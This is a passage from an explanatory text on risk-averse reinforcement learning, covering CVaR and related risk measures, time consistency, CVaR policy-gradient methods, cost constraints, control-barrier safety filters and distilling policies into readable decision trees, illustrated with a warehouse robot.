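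Even with clean data, CVaR is hard to estimate. In a test of 1,000 episodes, each extra collision lowers B's estimated 5% CVaR by 2 points. The number of collisions typically varies by four or five in either direction, which moves the estimate by about 9 points.

Expectiles, like CVaR, are coherent measures that focus on bad outcomes. An expectile is the level at which shortfalls below balance surpluses above, with shortfalls counting more. If shortfalls count 19 times as much, B's expectile is about −16. Delage (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making* that expectiles are the only coherent measures that are also elicitable, meaning that one can estimate them by minimising a single error score, as in ordinary regression.

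### Risk over the episode or at each step

All the scores above are static, meaning that they apply the measure once, to the return of the whole episode. A nested measure applies it at every step, by replacing the average in the Bellman equation:

V(s) = CVaR(α)[r + γV(s′)]

Suppose a coin toss decides what an agent can earn. After heads it earns 0 or 10, after tails 4 or 6, and all four outcomes are equally likely. The static 50% CVaR is the average of the two worst outcomes, 0 and 4, which is 2. The nested version applies the 50% CVaR at each step, starting from the last. This gives 0 after heads and 4 after tails. The worst half of those two values is 0, so the nested CVaR is 0.

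*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) describes nested measures as the more conservative approach. They often are, because pessimism can accumulate from step to step. Over ten coin tosses, a nested 50% CVaR can depend entirely on one sequence with a probability of 1 in 1,024. But a nested measure can also be less conservative. With the same four outcomes and α = 75%, the nested CVaR is 3.78 and the static CVaR is 3.33, because the nested measure gives some weight to the 10 and the static one gives it none.

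A nested score also depends on when the uncertainty is resolved. If heads led to 0 or 4 and tails to 6 or 10, the four final outcomes would be the same, but the nested 75% CVaR would be 3.33 instead of 3.78. *RA-PbRL* (2024) gives an example of two policies with the same reward distribution. Both have a static CVaR of 0.41, but their nested CVaRs are 0.33 and 0.36. For the same reason, a robot that decides every second has a different nested objective from one that decides every minute, even if α is the same.

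### When the best plan changes halfway

The main argument for nested measures is that an agent optimising a static one can choose a plan and later prefer to abandon it. Suppose an agent maximises 75% CVaR, the mean of the worst 75% of outcomes, and a fair coin is tossed. Tails pays 0, and heads lets the agent choose between a sure 4 and an even gamble on 3 or 20. Before the toss, planning to take the 4 scores 1.33 and planning to gamble scores 1, so the agent plans to take the 4. If the coin lands heads, the gamble scores 8.67 and the agent prefers it to the 4.

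| | Sure 4 | Gamble on 3 or 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| After heads | 4.00 | 8.67 |

Before the toss, the worst 75% of outcomes consists of all the tails and half of the heads. With the sure 4, the average of these outcomes is (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 4) / 0.75 = 1.33. With the gamble, the worse half of the heads outcomes is the 3, so the average is 1. The agent should therefore plan to take the sure 4. But once the coin has come up heads, tails is no longer possible, and the worst 75% includes half of the chance of 20. The gamble is now worth (0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 20) / 0.75 = 8.67, so the agent should switch to it, a reversal known as time inconsistency.

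The original plan becomes consistent if α changes during the episode. Only half of the heads outcomes were in the original tail, so after heads the right α is 50%. At that level the gamble is worth 3, so the sure 4 is better. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a general result of this kind but warns that the sequence of α values is difficult to derive. An agent can instead keep a fixed target for its total return, here 4, and minimise the expected amount by which the return falls below it. It must then keep track of what it has earned so far, which the formula in *Beyond CVaR* (2025) does by subtracting each reward from the target and dividing the remainder by γ.

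There is a good case for committing to the first plan. An owner usually cares about the result of the whole shift, which is what the static measure describes. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) makes this argument and adds that step-by-step measures are short-sighted and hard to estimate. In finance, *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) notes that forcing time consistency on problems that combine the average with CVaR can produce undesirable strategies, whereas commitment keeps a fixed minimum target that investors tend to like. Commitment is also easier for a machine than for a person, since a frozen policy can't change its plan. However, engineers would undo the commitment if they replanned in the middle of an episode with the original α.

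With a nested measure, the best choice depends only on the current state, so the agent needs no record of its past earnings and replanning does not conflict with the original plan. In the example, the nested 75% CVaR ranks the gamble higher both before the toss, by 2.89 to 1.33, and after heads. The disadvantage is that a value such as 2.89 is hard to interpret, which *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) identifies as the usual drawback of nested measures.

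Nested CVaR doesn't fully guarantee consistency either. Suppose a coin toss pays 0 on tails and offers a choice between 4 and 6 on heads. The nested 50% CVaR before the toss is 0 for both choices, so a policy that takes the 4 counts as optimal, even though the 6 is better after heads. *Beyond CVaR* shows that giving the average some weight in the measure avoids such ties.

For most coherent measures, static and nested risk unavoidably conflict. Shapiro and Li note that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, just the average and the worst case can be written in nested form unchanged. The entropic measure, which is not coherent, can also be nested this way if there is no discounting, because the average of e^(−βG) over two steps is the average over the first step of the averages over the second. With discounting, β has to be multiplied by γ at every step,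 so at γ = 0.9 it falls to about a third of its original value after ten steps.

Time consistency is also a weak recommendation by itself. Shapiro and Li prove that any policy that no other policy beats in every outcome can be made time-consistent by constructing suitable risk measures for later steps. Because these measures depend on the policy, they can only justify a policy that has already been chosen.

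### Risk aversion as robustness

CVaR is also the answer to a question about wrong probabilities. Suppose an opponent may change the probabilities of the outcomes, but may not make any outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it was. CVaR is the lowest average return the opponent can cause:

CVaR(α) = min E_q[G], with q(outcome) ≤ p(outcome)/α

At α = 5%, the opponent can make B's collisions 20 times as likely, which raises their probability from 2% to 40% and lowers B's average to 0.4 × (−88) + 0.6 × 12 = −28. So even if the owner has underestimated the collision rate by a factor of up to 20, B's true average is no worse than −28.

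The entropic measure has a similar interpretation, in which the opponent can change the probabilities by any amount, but larger changes incur a larger penalty. At β = 0.1, the opponent's best choice makes B collide in 99.8% of episodes, which shows how pessimistic that value of β is for this problem.

Risk-averse decision-making is connected to robust decision-making, in which an agent looks for the policy with the best return under the worst model in a permitted set. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) proves the connection for static CVaR in an MDP. In the robust problem, an opponent changes the transition probabilities at each step but has a fixed budget for the whole episode. With a budget of 20, an opponent who makes one bad event four times as likely can make the rest of that path at most five times as likely.

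Under nested CVaR, the opponent gets a new budget at every step. At α = 50%, the nested measure treats the warehouse robot's 10% chance of a breakdown on a low battery as 20% on every such trip. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows why this is easier to solve than a problem with one budget shared across all steps. A Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting states and discount factors only if the opponent can, in effect, choose separately in each state. A shared budget breaks this condition, so the agent has to keep track of how much remains. Grand-Clément describes a related model, "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", in which the opponent may depart from the expected probabilities only a fixed number of times. The usual methods can solve that problem if the state includes the number of departures so far.

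This protection doesn't cover outcomes missing from the simulator, because changing the weights of outcomes can't add new ones. If the simulator contains no forklifts, B never collides in it, and B's CVaR is 12 at every α.

### Chance and ignorance

*Robustness During Learning, Interaction and Adaptation for Autonomous Driving* (Eriksson, 2023) separates aleatory uncertainty, which is chance in the environment itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the environment. The robust reading blurs this distinction by treating uncertainty about the model as if it were more bad luck. A car's mechanics are mostly predictable, so chance may play only a small part once engineers know how the car behaves, but before that they may be very uncertain. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

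B's 2% collision rate could arise in two ways. In the first, every episode carries a 2% risk. In the second, there is a 10% probability that the building has a dangerous corner, and B collides in 20% of episodes if the corner exists and never if it doesn't. The distribution of returns for a single episode is the same in both cases. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls a measure law-invariant if it depends only on this distribution. VaR, CVaR and the entropic measure are all law-invariant, so each gives both cases the same score.

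Over 100 episodes, the first case is likely to produce about two collisions, and 20 are almost impossible. The second has a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of about 20. To capture this difference, a designer can calculate the average return in each possible building, 12 or −8, and apply the risk measure to those averages. The 10% CVaR is then −8 with the suspected corner and 10 without it. This comparison also shows that the next step is to inspect the building.

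### The case for the plain average

Risk aversion can substantially reduce total return. If B earned 15 in ordinary episodes instead of 12, it would average 12.94, but its 5% CVaR would still be only −26, so a CVaR agent would choose A. For a fleet of 100 robots working 36,500 shifts a year, choosing A would lower the yearly return by about 107,000. The yearly total would have a standard deviation of only about 2,800, so B would almost certainly earn more, despite about 730 collisions. When risks are small, independent and repeated, they largely cancel out, and a measure applied to each shift separately does not account for this.

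People also accept small risks of disaster for ordinary benefits. Noorani (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Risk-Sensitivity*, estimates that the daily risk of dying in a road accident in the United States is less than one in a million. Most people would think it irrational to refuse to travel because of that risk. Noorani concludes that policies designed for the worst case may be too conservative to use, and favours the entropic measure as a milder alternative.

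Risk aversion doesn't always reduce average performance. In *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026), agents had to cross a simulated maze with teleporters. They succeeded in 38% of attempts when trained on the average, 44% with the entropic measure and 54% with CVaR, though the CVaR result was uncertain (±16 points over five seeds). The paper proposes its own measure, which did better still, and warns that CVaR can become too conservative.

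A deeper objection is that a correct reward would already reflect how bad disasters are. If −88 fully reflects the harm of a collision, the average already accounts for it, and a risk measure counts it again. Ranking policies by the entropic measure is the same as ranking them by the average of −e^(−βG), so this kind of risk aversion is just a different way of valuing the total return. But most rewards are given at each step and added up, and a value that depends on the total usually can't be split into per-step rewards unless the agent also tracks its running total. Designers often don't know how large the penalty for a disaster should be, as the engineers of the factory heating system found. Even a correct penalty doesn't help if the estimated probability of disaster is wrong. With the original returns, B's average equals A's at a collision rate of 2%, but is only 8 at 4%.

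The choice of α is harder to defend. The definition of CVaR gives no reason to prefer 5% to 1% or 20%, and designers can't easily postpone the choice. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives an example in which the best policies for starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% take three different actions in the same state at the same current risk level, so no single policy that depends only on the state and current risk level is best for all three.

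Under the robust reading, the owner can choose α less arbitrarily, by judging how wrong the estimated probabilities could be. If B earns 15 in ordinary episodes, it has a higher average than A until the collision rate reaches 4.9%, about 2.4 times the estimate. Any α below 41% allows for an error of that size and favours A. If −88 correctly reflects how bad a collision is and testing has ruled out a collision rate as high as 4.9%, the owner has little reason to give up B's higher average.

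## How are agents trained to avoid rare bad outcomes, and does it work?

An agent that optimises CVaR has to learn mainly from its bad episodes, which become rarer as it improves. The most direct method adjusts the policy to raise the CVaR of its returns. Other methods still maximise the average return but limit how much harm the agent may do, or correct dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. All of these can work in simulated tasks that offer a clearly safer option, but the direct CVaR method often fails even there.

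### The CVaR policy gradient

A policy gradient method runs the current policy for a batch of episodes. It then changes the policy's parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network, to make actions from high-return episodes more likely and actions from low-return episodes less likely. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the equivalent for CVaR.

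Let f(z) be the probability density of the return under the current policy, and let v be its VaR at level α. Then

CVaR = (1/α) ∫ z f(z) dz and ∫ f(z) dz = α,

where both integrals run over returns up to v. A change in θ alters both f and v. Differentiating the second equation gives

∫ (∂f/∂θ) dz + f(v) ∂v/∂θ = 0,

and differentiating the first gives

∂CVaR/∂θ = (1/α) [∫ z (∂f/∂θ) dz + v f(v) ∂v/∂θ].

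The term ∂v/∂θ is hard to calculate, but the previous equation lets us replace f(v) ∂v/∂θ with −∫ (∂f/∂θ) dz:

∂CVaR/∂θ = (1/α) ∫ (z − v) (∂f/∂θ) dz

Since ∂f/∂θ equals f times ∂ log f/∂θ, this is an average over the worst α of episodes, which the agent can estimate by sampling. The probability of an episode is a product of transition probabilities, which don't depend on θ, and action probabilities π(a|s), which do. Only the action probabilities remain in the derivative, so the agent doesn't need to know how its environment works. For N episodes with returns Rᵢ, the estimate is

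(1/αN) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − v) Σₜ ∂ log π(aₜ|sₜ)/∂θ,

where the outer sum includes only episodes with Rᵢ ≤ v. Ordinary policy gradients also subtract a constant from the return, but there any constant gives the right answer on average. Here it has to be the VaR. Tamar and colleagues show that applying the ordinary formula to the worst episodes without subtracting v can produce an arbitrarily large error.

At α = 5%, only 5 episodes in a batch of 100 enter the sum. For the warehouse robot's Policy B, these are typically two collisions at −88 and three ordinary shifts at 12. The VaR is 12, so each collision has a weight of −100 and each ordinary shift has a weight of 0. The update makes the actions in the two collision episodes less likely, and the other 98 episodes contribute nothing. In 13% of batches, the policy doesn't change because no collision occurs.

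Tamar and colleagues tested the method on Tetris, with α = 5% and 1,000 games per update. They gave 1 point for clearing a single line and 16 for clearing four at once, so waiting for a big score was risky but could earn more points. Compared with an ordinary policy gradient, their method produced a lower average score and a higher CVaR. The agent was less likely to build deep, narrow gaps, which can earn many points when a piece fills them but also raise the stack. At α = 1%, with 200 games per update, only two games counted toward each update. In this setting, importance sampling, which draws bad games more often and reduces their weight to compensate, more than doubled the speed of learning.

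### Why the method can miss good policies

The weights in the CVaR gradient are never positive, so the agent can learn to avoid what it did in its worst episodes but never directly learns to repeat what it did in its best ones. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this "blindness to success".

The demonstration uses a simulated maze where reaching the target earns 16 points and each step loses 1, up to a total of 32. The shortest route crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes. The guard deducts a random number of points averaging 32, so crossing the zone loses 6.4 points on average. The short route has the higher average return, but a longer route around the zone has the higher 5% CVaR.

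During training with the standard CVaR gradient, the agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch. None of these episodes ranked among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned from them. In most updates, the agent had wandered in all of the worst episodes without meeting the guard or reaching the target, and each had the same return of −32. The VaR was then also −32, so every weight was zero and the gradient vanished.

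Larger batches do not solve the problem. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a quarter of all episodes share the lowest return and α is 5%, the chance of escaping in a million updates of 400 episodes each is below one in ten million.

The remedy has two parts. Training starts with α at 100%, which is the ordinary average, and lowers it to the target level over the first 80% of updates, so that successful episodes count early on. A sampler also learns which conditions lead to bad returns and produces them more often, for example by making guards more common and increasing the penalty for meeting them. Only the combination worked in the maze. The agent learned the short route when α was lowered gradually without the sampler, and it still overlooked the long route when the sampler was used alone.

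The combined method also did well in a driving game where the agent follows an erratic car. The leading car brakes hard in only about 4% of episodes, and the researchers set α to 1%. The combined method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines, by keeping a larger distance and using the gas and brake less often. The agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient, whose objective was CVaR, had a worse CVaR than an agent trained on the plain average. In a third task, allocating computer servers, the standard CVaR agent kept eight servers running at all times, while the combined method normally ran five and added more when demand peaked.

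The sampler needs some control over the training conditions. A simulator can generate more emergency-braking situations, but a company training a robot in a real warehouse can't increase how often forklifts cross the robot's path.

Luo (2024), in *Policy Learning under Uncertainty and Risk*, proposed a remedy without this requirement. In many tasks, caution matters only in some situations. For example, a robot can cross an empty hall as a risk-neutral robot would and be cautious only near the loading bay. Luo therefore mixes a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one. The risk-neutral policy can learn from all episodes, and it keeps the agent reaching its goal, which prevents the flat tail of equally bad returns.

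The mixture works less well when the two policies conflict. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) tested it in a simulated moon landing. Landing on the right gave an average bonus of 70 with a standard deviation of 100, so the bonus averaged about −70 in the worst fifth of cases. At α = 20%, the agent should have landed on the left, but the mixture converged to the risk-neutral policy and landed on the right.

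### Learning from every episode

CVaR can also be written in a form that uses all episodes, which Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR(α) = max over b of { b − E[(b − R)⁺]/α }

Here (b − R)⁺ is the shortfall of the return R below a target b, or zero if the return reaches the target. The best b is the VaR. For Policy B at α = 5%, this is 12. Ordinary shifts have no shortfall and collisions have a shortfall of 100, so the average shortfall is 0.02 × 100 = 2, and the formula gives 12 − 2/0.05 = −28, as before. Other targets give lower scores:

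| Target b | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | −29.2 |
| 12 | −28 | −28 |
| 14 | −66 | −66 |

A's highest score is 10 and B's is −28, so A is better. But with b fixed at 12, the two policies tie.

For a fixed b, the agent only has to minimise an average shortfall, so the usual methods apply. However, the best action depends on how much reward the agent has already collected. Suppose b is 10 and the robot can finish its shift with a job that gives a reward of 2 for certain or one that gives 0 or 5 with equal probability. If it has collected 8 so far, the certain job removes the shortfall, while the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 1. If it has collected only 5, the certain job leaves a shortfall of 3 and the gamble an average of 2.5, so the gamble is better. The robot may be in the same place with the same battery charge in both cases, so the reward collected so far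 has to be part of its state. Many practical methods leave it out for simplicity, as Tamar and colleagues did in Tetris, and accept that the resulting policy may not be the best possible.

Mead and colleagues turned the formula into a training method. Minimising the shortfall below b is the same as maximising the average return after capping every return at b. Their agent therefore trains on every episode, with returns capped at b. After each step, it receives only the part of the reward that lies below the cap, so it gets feedback before the episode ends.

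In a version of the guarded maze, all six training runs with capping found the best route for 5% CVaR. None of the six runs with the standard CVaR gradient learned to reach the target. A stronger baseline, which applied the PPO algorithm only to the worst episodes, found the best route in two runs, the short route in one and no route to the target in three.

Capping also helped in a betting game with 16 tokens, six bets and an 80% chance of winning each bet. Staking everything on every bet gives the highest average result but loses all the tokens in 74% of games. An agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient learned to bet almost nothing, even though moderate bets would have improved results in the worst fifth of games.

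The cap is difficult to choose because the proof requires the VaR of the best policy, which is unknown at the start. The method therefore estimates it from recent episodes and sets a minimum for the cap. In the mazes, using the theoretically correct value as the minimum gave worse results than using a much lower one, because the agent settled on the short route before it had discovered the long one. In the moon landing, finding a suitable minimum required first training a risk-neutral agent for another 400,000 steps.

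### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full range of possible returns from each state instead of only their average, usually as a list of quantiles such as the 5th, 15th and 25th percentiles.

The agent can learn a quantile by making unequal corrections. To estimate the 5th percentile, it raises its estimate by 0.05 units when a sampled return is higher and lowers it by 0.95 units when the return is lower. The corrections balance when 5% of returns fall below the estimate. The agent can do this before an episode ends by replacing the sampled return with the next reward plus a randomly chosen quantile of the discounted return from the next state, as in the Bellman equation.

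From such a list the agent can calculate the CVaR of every action, but it still has to try risky actions often enough to learn their bad outcomes. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, encourage this by moving some probability from the bad end of the estimated distribution to the good end. The agent then explores optimistically, which is meant to help it learn a cautious policy sooner. This is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real robot the exploration could cause the accidents that the training is meant to prevent.

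Choosing the action with the best CVaR at each step doesn't generally maximise the CVaR of the whole episode, because static CVaR is time-inconsistent.

A widely used correction, proposed in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, makes the current risk level part of the state. The method starts from a correct formula for the CVaR of a fixed policy, in which an opponent divides the risk budget among the possible next states. It then looks for the best action at each state and risk level. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this last step can fail, however finely the method divides the range of risk levels.

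A coin toss illustrates the problem. Tails pays 6, and on heads the agent chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 20. At α = 50%, planning to take the 4 gives a CVaR of 4, because the worst half of outcomes is then all the heads. Planning to gamble gives 3, because the worst half is then an equal mix of 0s and 6s. The best possible CVaR is therefore 4.

In the decomposition, the opponent chooses a number y between 0 and 1. Heads has a weight of y and is evaluated at risk level y, while tails has a weight of 1 − y. For each y, the method separately chooses the best action, taking the sure 4 if y is below 0.625 and the gamble if it is above. The opponent's best response is y = 0.625, where both actions have a CVaR of 4, so the score is 0.625 × 4 + 0.375 × 6 = 4.75.

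No real policy can achieve 4.75, because the calculation lets the agent choose its action after seeing the opponent's choice of y. A real agent has to commit to one action after heads, and the worst case then depends on that action. If the agent could decline the coin toss and receive a sure 4.5, the method would wrongly reject the 4.5.

VaR doesn't have this problem. The 5% VaR is at least 10 exactly when the return has at least a 95% probability of reaching 10, and an agent can maximise the probability of reaching a target step by step if it knows how much it still needs. Hau and colleagues later used this to build a method that learns the best achievable quantiles from experience. While acting, the agent subtracts each reward from its target and looks up which quantile level in the new state corresponds to the remainder.

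*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses quantiles at all levels from 0 to α, whose average is the CVaR, because a single VaR ignores the outcomes below it. It adds this quantile objective to the standard CVaR gradient so that good episodes also contribute to learning.

The researchers compared five CVaR methods, with ten training runs each and only 20 episodes per update. In a maze with α = 10%, the standard CVaR gradient, which uses only the worst two episodes in each update, again failed. Return capping learned to reach the goal but didn't find the safe route in every run, even though the researchers gave it the correct cap. The new method converged quickly to the safe route. In the moon-landing task, it was the only method that almost always landed on the safe side.

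This landing task was easier than Mead and colleagues' version because the risky side had no higher average reward, so the agent lost nothing by avoiding it. Luo and Delage also left out two walking tasks because agents could earn high returns while wandering near the start, which made it unclear what would count as risk-averse behaviour. They haven't proved that the quantile part of their method converges to the best policy. The two papers' different results for return capping may be partly due to different training setups, so it is too early to name a best method.

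In all these experiments, bad outcomes were fairly common. If B's collisions happened in one episode in 10,000 instead of one in 50, its 5% CVaR would be 12 − 100 × 0.0001/0.05 = 11.8, and a CVaR agent would prefer it to A. The agent would prefer A only if α were below 0.5%, and then at most two episodes in a batch of 400 would count toward the CVaR. Only one batch in 25 would contain a collision. A designer who knows about a hazard this rare should probably produce it deliberately in training or forbid it directly.

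### Limits on average cost

A constrained Markov decision process separates harm from reward. Each step has a reward and a cost, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the agent has to maximise the average return while keeping the average total cost C per episode at or below a limit d:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

The designer no longer has to decide how many deliveries a collision is worth, only how many collisions are acceptable. The usual training method looks for the exchange rate automatically. It subtracts a penalty λ for each unit of cost, giving the Lagrangian

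E[R] − λ(E[C] − d),

and after each batch it adjusts the penalty by a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(average cost in the batch − d))

If costs are too high, the penalty rises, and if they are below the limit, it falls.

A limit on average cost can still allow Policy B, which averages 0.02 collisions per episode and so satisfies a limit of 0.05. If B earned 12.1 in each ordinary episode, its average return would be 10.098, slightly more than A's, and the constrained agent would choose B. The penalty would fall to zero because the constraint would have no effect.

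Lowering the limit to 0.01 rules out B and shows how the update behaves. With λ starting at 0 and η = 10, each batch under B raises λ by 0.1. B remains the better choice until λ exceeds 4.9, so the robot drives through the loading bay for about 50 updates. Then it switches to A, λ falls, and the robot returns to B. If the agent can switch freely between the two, it will follow B about half the time. The average cost over these updates approaches the limit, even though B violates it. An engineer who saves the final policy may therefore save B.

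Designers can limit CVaR instead. Requiring a 5% CVaR of return of at least 0 would exclude B, whose CVaR is about −28. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (Prashanth, 2014) estimates CVaR with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula and follows gradients for both the objective and the constraint. *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2014) develops related algorithms that balance average cost against the CVaR of cost. Both approaches are guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. Estimating a CVaR constraint also depends, again, on the few worst episodes.

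Agents can also satisfy a constraint in training but violate it in deployment, as the simulated navigation agents did when they exceeded their cost limit.

### Filters that correct dangerous actions

A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out and changes it if necessary. Unlike a penalty, it acts before any harm occurs, so the agent doesn't need to experience collisions to avoid them.

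One common kind uses a control barrier function, h(q), which measures the safety margin at position q. For a mobile robot, it can be the distance to the nearest obstacle, minus the radii of the robot and the obstacle. The robot is safe as long as h is not negative. The filter requires the velocity v to satisfy

∇h(q) · v ≥ −κ h(q),

where ∇h is the direction in which the margin grows fastest and κ is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, so the robot may approach an obstacle only at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. If κ is 1 per second and the robot is half a metre away, it may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second. At 10 centimetres, the limit is 0.1 metres per second.

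If the policy proposes a velocity that breaks the rule, the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies it:

v_safe = v + [−κh − ∇h · v] ∇h / |∇h|²

A robot half a metre from the obstacle and driving straight at it at 1 metre per second would slow to 0.5 metres per second. Any sideways motion would stay the same.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, used this filter during training and added a penalty whenever it had to intervene. They wanted the policy to learn safe behaviour so that the robot could later run without the filter. In a simulated two-dimensional navigation task, they tested each policy in 1,000 random environments and counted how often it reached the goal:

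| Training | Success with filter in use | Success without filter in use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | not tested | 51.4% |
| Safety penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty and filter | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the filter did well until the researchers removed the filter, and then did worse than the policy trained without any protection. It had never encountered the consequences of its own bad actions. Adding the penalty mostly fixed this, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

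The combined method did slightly better than the penalty alone (92.7% vs. 91.9%), but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The difference was larger with random disturbances added to the robot's motion (91.7% vs. 87.6%). The filter also prevented collisions during training, which the penalty alone did not.

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation and ran them on the real robot without a filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, whereas it caught its feet on them and stumbled when using a policy trained without the safety terms. The paper reports no success rates for the real robot, so these trials show that the behaviour can carry over to hardware but not how often it fails.

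The theoretical guarantee is narrower than these demonstrations. After k time steps of length Δt, it says that

h ≥ (1 − κΔt)ᵏ h₀ − μ/(κΔt),

where h₀ is the initial margin and μ limits the error from treating continuous motion as a series of short steps. As Δt shrinks, the last term approaches zero and the margin stays positive. With a step of fixed length, the guarantee allows a slightly negative margin, which could mean a collision.

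The proof assumes that the robot moves at exactly the velocity the filter chooses, with no delay, slipping or limit on braking. It also assumes that h is correct and smooth, and that the robot stays within a bounded region. Even the simulated task violates the smoothness assumption, because the gradient of the distance to the nearest obstacle changes abruptly when a different obstacle becomes the nearest. A filter based on known obstacles also can't protect against one that the sensors miss, such as a forklift.

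The guarantee covers only actions that satisfy the filter's condition, and without the filter the learned policy may choose actions that don't. The humanoid ran without the filter, so it had no guarantee. Yang and colleagues left the filter out because noisy estimates of the robot's position make it difficult to use on real hardware, where a guarantee would be most valuable.

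## Can a policy be made simple enough for people to read and check?

The humanoid robot in the safety-filter experiments ran without a guarantee because nobody could show which actions its neural network would choose in every situation. If a policy is short enough, people may be able to check it. Here is one for the warehouse robot, written as a decision tree, a series of tests that ends in an action:

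```
if battery below 20%:                 drive to the charger
else if obstacle closer than 1 metre: stop
else:                                 fetch the next item
```

A supervisor can read this tree and predict that the robot will head for the charger at 15% battery. The supervisor can also see that the policy never tests for obstacles when the battery is low, so the robot would drive into a person standing in front of the charger. Swapping the first two tests fixes this fault. Software can then prove that no combination of battery level and distance makes the robot drive with an obstacle closer than 1 metre. This is called formal verification, and it covers every situation in a stated set instead of a sample of them.

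A policy written as a decision tree with 1,000 tests may be easy for software to verify but far too long for a person to read.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one that is easier for people to understand because it obeys constraints specific to its field of use. They stress that such a model lets people decide whether to trust it, but doesn't necessarily create trust. For example, a supervisor who reads the tree above should decide not to trust it. They also think interpretability is probably unnecessary when little is at stake or when people can check each decision afterwards.

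A decision tree counts as an interpretable policy only if it controls the robot. If a neural network controls the robot and the tree only describes the network, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and may be wrong.

### Measuring readability

Studies with human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers usually rely on proxies such as the number of nodes in a tree (its tests and end points) or the length of a program. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses two proxies, based on a distinction made by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. The time a computer needs to work out one action represents the effort of working it out by hand, and the policy's size in bytes represents the effort of reading all of it.

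One policy can be easier than another to follow for a single decision but longer to read in full. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, the end points that name an action, contains 1,023 tests, but each decision uses only ten of them. A small neural network with eight inputs, two hidden layers of four units and four possible actions has only 64 weights, but every decision uses all of them. Kohler and colleagues also found this pattern in their measurements. They first had to rewrite every policy as plain Python that performs one operation at a time, because built-in array operations made policies of very different sizes look equally simple.

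Neither proxy measures whether the inputs mean anything to the reader. A test on "distance to the nearest person" takes as long to compute as a test on "input 17". The proxies also describe single decisions, while people care about behaviour over a whole episode, so a supervisor may understand every rule and still not foresee where the robot will end up. Kohler and colleagues compared their results with earlier user studies but did not run a new study.

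### VIPER

Decision trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning. Policy gradients need small changes in the parameters to cause small changes in behaviour, but a tree's tests jump from no to yes. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, avoided this problem with distillation, in which a simpler policy learns to imitate a more complex one. Their method, VIPER, is now mainly of historical interest, but later work still builds on it or compares itself with it. It works as follows:

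1. Train a neural network by ordinary reinforcement learning. VIPER also needs Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the network.
2. Run the network and record each state together with the network's action.
3. Fit a decision tree to these examples, giving more weight to states in which a mistake is expensive.
4. Run the tree, record the states it visits, and label each with the action the network would have chosen.
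5. Add these examples to the earlier ones, fit a new tree, and repeat from step 4.
6. Keep the tree that performs best in testing.

Step 4 comes from an older algorithm, DAgger. A tree that makes a small mistake can reach states the network never visits, and without examples from those states it can't learn to recover. Kohler and colleagues confirmed that training the tree only on states the network visits works worse.

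VIPER's main addition was the weights. Bastani and colleagues start from an exact formula for the return that a tree loses by differing from the network:

loss = Σₜ E[V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

V is the network's value, aₜ is the tree's action, and the average is over the states the tree visits. Each term is the cost of one mistake, and is zero when the tree and the network agree. VIPER simplifies this by weighting each state by the cost of its worst action:

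w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Suppose the warehouse robot makes 1,000 decisions between driving on and braking. The way is clear in 990 of them, and braking by mistake loses 0.1 units of reward. A forklift is close in the other ten, and driving on loses 100. A tree that always drives on matches the network in 99% of states, but all its accidents happen in the other 1%. A more cautious tree that brakes for every forklift, but also brakes unnecessarily 50 times, matches in only 95%. Its mistakes lose 5 units of reward in total, compared with 1,000 for the first tree. An algorithm that only counts disagreements would choose the first tree. With VIPER's weights, the ten forklift states make up 91% of the training data, so the algorithm would choose the cautious tree.

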